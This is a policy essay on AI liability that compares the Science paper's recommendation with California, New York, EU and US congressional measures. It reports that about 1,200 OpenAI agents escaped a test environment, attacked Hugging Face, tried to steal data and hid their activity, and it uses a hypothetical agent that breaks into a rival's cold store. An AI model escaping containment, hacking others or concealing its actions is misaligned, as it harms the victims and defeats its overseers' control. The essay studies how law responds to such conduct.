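They less obviously address harms that are merely diffuse. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give election interference as an example in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, a Lawfare article published four days after the *Science* paper. Election interference harms a society without injuring anyone or destroying property, so nobody has an ordinary claim for damages. Safety standards could require precautions against it long before a model was dangerous enough to need a licence.

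Van der Merwe and colleagues would rather have both regulation and tort law, but would probably take regulation if they had to choose. Courts can judge a new kind of failure without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and a company may find it harder to lobby courts in many states than a single regulator. Courts also treat a breach of safety rules as powerful evidence of negligence, while compliance usually isn't a complete defence, so a developer has some reason to do more than the rules require. The main drawback of tort law is that it is slow, since a case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. Most cases also end in settlements that make no new law.

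### The evidence a lawsuit needs

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", as published in *Science*, says that liability can create incentives "together with consequential evaluations and safety cases". "Consequential" presumably means that a bad result has consequences, such as a delayed release. The combination matters because a victim has to prove a lot. In one of the earlier test cases, a delivery agent broke into a rival's cold store and spoiled the stock. At first the rival may know only that the refrigeration failed. It has to find out that an AI agent was responsible and whose it was, and then show that the developer could have foreseen and prevented the break-in.

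Incident reports could show that the same agent had broken into other companies' systems. Auditors could find out whether it did so in tests. The safety case would list the hazards the developer had identified and the safeguards it had promised. If break-ins were on the list and the promised safeguard was switched off, the developer would have little defense. None of this would help the rival if confidentiality kept the records from its lawyers.

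Companies already produce some evidence of the risks they know about. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Van der Merwe and colleagues think that companies' acknowledgements of possible misuse will help victims argue that the misuse was foreseeable. A warning as broad as Anthropic's would not prove much about whether harm at a cold store was foreseeable.

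The threat of lawsuits can discourage companies from looking for risks, so van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and keep records, or count such records in their favour. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes two more radical options for AI agents: immunity from liability to encourage openness, and no-fault schemes that compensate victims regardless of blame. A no-fault scheme might pay victims faster, but it gives developers no reason to be careful unless they pay into it according to their risk. Mandatory audits and reports, which Bengio and colleagues recommend, preserve developers' reason to be careful and make it harder for a company to benefit from ignorance.

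Transparency also has limits. Weil and Arnold note that climate science has been reasonably clear for decades, but that this has not been nearly enough to change how fossil fuel companies behave.

### Liability for false safety claims

The *Science* paper's second liability proposal, at the end of the passage on safety cases, is that governments should hold developers liable if their safety claims are "later falsified". "Falsified" here means disproved, not forged, because the paper calls for safety cases made up of claims that evidence could show to be wrong.

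The main recommendation is explicitly about harms, but this one does not mention them, so it does not make clear whether somebody must have suffered harm before a developer is liable. Suppose a developer assures the regulator that its model cannot help an amateur break into a bank's payment system. Three months after release, an outside tester shows that it can, and the developer fixes the fault before any criminal notices. The developer's claim was false, but nobody was harmed. The government could fine the developer if "liable" includes penalties, but the developer would owe nothing if the word only means having to pay compensation.

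The second reading seems more natural, because governments are the ones holding the developer liable and a test can disprove a claim without anyone getting hurt. It would also make the proposal more useful. Suppose the $5 billion developer falsely told the regulator that it had taken the $50 million precaution. The company could never pay for the disaster, but it could pay a fine of $250 million. If the regulator has a 10% chance each year of finding out, that fine adds $25 million to the expected cost of skipping the precaution. Together with the $25 million in expected damages, this equals the cost of the precaution, so any larger fine would make skipping it more expensive than taking it.

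The authors don't say whether an honest mistake would count, such as when a developer tests its model thoroughly and reports the results truthfully but turns out to be wrong. Under the main recommendation, the developer could argue that it had no reasonable way to prevent the harm, but the shorter proposal includes no such defence. If every mistaken claim led to a fine, developers would learn to make weaker claims, such as that their tests had found no dangerous ability rather than that the model had none. A regulator would then have to reject safety cases too vague to disprove.

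### Innovation and open release

Making developers pay for harm could also slow useful work, especially by those who publish their models' weights. The best reply is that the recommendation covers only frontier AI, so a university that releases a small model would face whatever liability it faces today. Weil and Arnold think that excessive litigation is least likely where the trigger for liability is clear and rare, as it is for extreme harms.

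The reply does not help a company that publishes the weights of a frontier model, and it is probably not meant to. But a model that was among the most powerful when its developer published it may be ordinary two years later, with thousands of copies still in use. Neither paper explains whether the developer would still be liable under the recommendation.

Another way to protect innovation is a conditional shield, which makes a developer immune from lawsuits if it follows certain rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of it because companies would have less reason to go beyond the rules, and safety practices might stop improving while it is still unclear what works. The frontier-only scope has less of this drawback because it preserves the incentive for the companies building the most dangerous models. Those companies also tend to be the largest and have the most to lose from a judgment.

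## How the recommendation was received and how later law compares

### Press coverage

On the day the preprint came out, the Guardian put liability in its headline, reporting that two "godfathers" of AI wanted companies held responsible for the harm they cause. Reuters, whose story Insurance Journal reprinted, led with the call to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety. It added that some companies, which it did not name, feared high compliance costs and "disproportionate liability risks". They seem to have been responding to earlier warnings about AI, not to the new paper. Russell dismissed the complaint that regulation stifles innovation, saying that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies, but he didn't mention lawsuits.

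Reuters also quoted the paper as saying that governments should make companies "legally liable" for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent. That sentence is not in the preprint's main text, which uses "regulators" instead of "governments" and "legally accountable" instead of "legally liable". It probably comes from the policy supplement. If so, the authors were already thinking of liability in the ordinary sense in 2023, and the new wording in *Science* changed the recommendation less than it seems to.

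In May 2024 the publicity no longer mentioned the liability recommendation. The University of Oxford press release left it out and listed four other priorities for governments: well-funded expert institutions, stricter risk assessments, safety cases, and standards that tighten as AI systems become more capable. Even Gillian Hadfield, one of the few authors with a legal background, used her quotations to argue for the spending target.

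The best-known dissent in October 2023 came from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and was then Meta's chief AI scientist. He told the Financial Times that the idea of AI wiping out humanity was preposterous. His objection was to the papers' premise about extreme risk, and one can accept it and still think that a developer should pay when its model empties somebody's bank account. LeCun objected to liability itself the following June, in a post about a California bill, arguing that making developers liable for bad uses of products built on their technology would stop technological development.

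### Researchers and the authors themselves

Technical papers on AI safety usually cite the *Science* paper to support the claim that advanced AI could cause extreme harm. Its sentences on liability have attracted much less attention. Lawyers had begun their own debate earlier. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in September 2022, a year before the preprint. Weil and Ramakrishnan argue mainly from case law and economics, and the recommendation contains neither, so they have little in it to engage with.

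The authors' clearest later statement on liability came in August 2024, when Bengio, Hinton and Russell, together with the law professor Lawrence Lessig, wrote to California's political leaders in support of Senate Bill 1047. They called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. To show how light it was, they pointed out that it would not make companies strictly liable even for a catastrophe. The letter shows that three of the authors knew the difference between strict liability and reasonable care and were willing to back a bill based on reasonable care, though they did not demand strict liability in it. It isn't evidence of what the other 22 thought.

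### California's vetoed bill

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, between the preprint and the *Science* paper. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, and some expensive modified versions of them. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

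The bill's legal standard is close to the recommendation, but the bill was more specific about what reasonable care means. A court was to consider the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the plans of companies with similarly powerful models. The last factor is a weak test if safeguards are poor across the industry, because poor safeguards then look normal, but the bill did not make it decisive.

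The bill covered a much narrower range of harms than the recommendation. If a gang had used a model to steal $5 million, the harm would have fallen far below the bill's threshold. Only public officials, chiefly the state attorney general, could have enforced the safety duties, so victims would have had to rely on ordinary tort law.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues also limit their recommendation to frontier AI, so his criticism applies to them too, although it has no bearing on whether negligence is the right standard.

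### The state laws that passed

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which contains no general duty to prevent harm, so a developer that causes a disaster has not necessarily violated it. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, even if no one was harmed.

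One part of California's SB 53 resembles the *Science* paper's second liability proposal, which concerns false safety claims. The law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Bengio and colleagues did not explain whether an honest mistake would count. SB 53 exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

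New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois lawmakers passed Senate Bill 315, on transparency and accountability for the largest models, in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would make this approach national. Its provisions include published safety plans, incident reports, outside audits and whistleblower protections, with civil penalties and injunctions for companies that fail to comply, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

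These measures match the *Science* paper's proposals on government insight into AI development, not its sentence on liability. They could still help someone suing under ordinary tort law, since ignoring a published plan is good evidence that the developer was careless.

### Europe's two directives

The European Commission's proposed AI liability directive would still have required fault but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused what the system did. The directive was the most direct attempt by any government to settle who has to prove what, which the recommendation leaves open. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

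The European Union adopted a new product liability directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, a question American courts have not settled. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but does not have to show that the company was careless. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, so the directive retains some of the withdrawn proposal in another form.

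The directive's preamble addresses almost the same problem as the clause that Bengio and colleagues added in *Science*. It states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Unlike the recommendation, the directive does not require the harm to be foreseeable, although a manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. The user who fell downstairs in the earlier example, in which a voice assistant disrupts a hearing implant, would have a better chance of compensation under the directive than under the recommendation.

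The directive is narrower in other ways. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work at all. It does not cover money lost to a scam. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect some developers who publish their models' weights.

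### Congress and the rogue agents

In the United States, liability became a prominent political issue in the autumn of 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. In the most discussed case, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents tried to steal data and hide their activity. Prosecutors would struggle to apply the main American hacking law, which requires proof of intent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports Weil's warning that an agent could do something a person would be prosecuted for, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposed three legal changes later that month.

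OpenAI was testing the agents, so it is doubtful whether the harm arose from "deploying" them, the word used in *Science*. The paper's broader phrase about harms from developers' models would cover the episode if OpenAI could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the escape.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded with the AI Agent Accountability Act. Reports differ on whether they had introduced it by the start of October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reported only plans to do so. 葉 (2026), in the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes separate liability tests for developers and operators. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have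 known that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking.

"Should have known" and "reasonable safeguards" are very close to "reasonably foreseen and prevented". The senators also make the same incentive argument as Bengio and colleagues. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they think liability would give companies more reason to stop rogue agents. But the bill covers only hacking, and its sanctions, which Murphy said could include prison for executives, are harsher than anything in either paper.

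At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm went further, according to LaCasse. He suggested giving consumers a right to sue when an agent commits a cyberattack, and strict liability where the attack leads to death or serious physical injury. Both would apply to developers and to the companies that deploy agents. Ohm also defended existing tort law as flexible enough for new situations, so he presumably sees strict liability as an addition for the worst cases.

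Most Republicans on the panel were less keen on new rules. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that they stressed competition with China, and that President Trump had just secured a set of safety commitments from AI executives that he called "morally binding". Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to be *legally* accountable, partly because competition puts those who voluntarily hold back at a disadvantage.

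The administration does favour liability, but for a different purpose. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. The *Science* paper also starts from existing liability frameworks, but it recommends that governments clarify the law and use liability alongside audits, safety cases and licensing. Existing law most needs that clarification if an agent can commit a burglary for which nobody is responsible.

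A "light-touch" federal framework that The Fulcrum summarises would not hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools. A developer would apparently not be liable even if a gang got past safeguards that the developer already knew to be faulty. That is hard to reconcile with the recommendation, under which this is one of the easiest cases for liability.

### Duties of care and strict liability

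Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who also worked on the Great American AI Act, published her own draft on 7 October. A press release carried by Targeted News Service gives its full name as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Third parties could win even if the developer had taken reasonable care. On this point the draft goes further than the recommendation by Bengio and colleagues, in which the word "prevented" would probably protect a careful developer.

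Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were meanwhile negotiating a bill that would give developers of the most capable models a "duty of care". In ordinary negligence law, a duty of care allows an injured person to sue, but the senators seem to mean something closer to regulation. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

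Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the government could stop a release, subject to a challenge in federal court, and that the bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. The wording of the override matters because most American tort law is state law. If the override covered ordinary negligence claims, the bill could leave victims with fewer rights than they have now.

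Two other proposals in Congress are closer to ordinary liability law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft from March, the Trump America AI Act, that would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would apply product liability law to AI so that parents and other consumers can sue, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

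The Future of Life Institute has also written a model bill for legislators. It would apply strict liability only to catastrophic harm, meaning at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims could sue, including in class actions, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to their business customers. Its companion bill on product liability (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would let courts hold distributors and deployers liable too. The companion bill treats the developer as the model's manufacturer unless somebody else has altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. That would partly settle when a retrained model stops being the developer's, which the recommendation leaves open.

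Some of these texts use nearly the same words as Bengio and colleagues, but this is weak evidence that the paper influenced them. Foreseeability and reasonable care are standard terms in negligence law, so anyone drafting a liability rule from existing law is likely to use them.

| Proposal or law | Who is liable | For which harms | Standard | Who may sue or enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* recommendation | Frontier developers and owners | Any kind, if foreseeable and preventable | Probably negligence | Not specified |
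| California SB 1047, vetoed | Developers of the largest models | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage or similar | Reasonable care | Mainly the attorney general |
| California SB 53, in force | Frontier developers | No harm required | Breach of reporting and honesty rules | Attorney general |
| EU product liability directive | Manufacturers, including software developers | Death, injury, some damage to property or data | Defect, without proof of fault | Injured individuals |
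| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking | Reasonable safeguards for developers | Federal and state attorneys general |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developers | Harm caused by AI agents | Liability despite reasonable care | People harmed |
| Senate duty-of-care talks | Developers of the most capable models | Catastrophic risks | Reasonable precautions | Federal government; private suits unclear |
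| Future of Life Institute strict liability bill | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm | Strict liability | Victims and attorneys general |

The recommendation and the later measures would treat the delivery agent that broke into a rival's cold store and spoiled the stock differently. Under the recommendation, the developer should be held responsible. The CLAIM Act would probably let the rival sue without proving carelessness. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, a prosecutor could charge the developer because it knew what the agent could do, but a conviction would not necessarily compensate the rival. The European directive would not compensate the rival, because it is a company, though a shopper who fell ill from the spoiled food might have a claim. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would not apply unless the break-in also caused a catastrophe.
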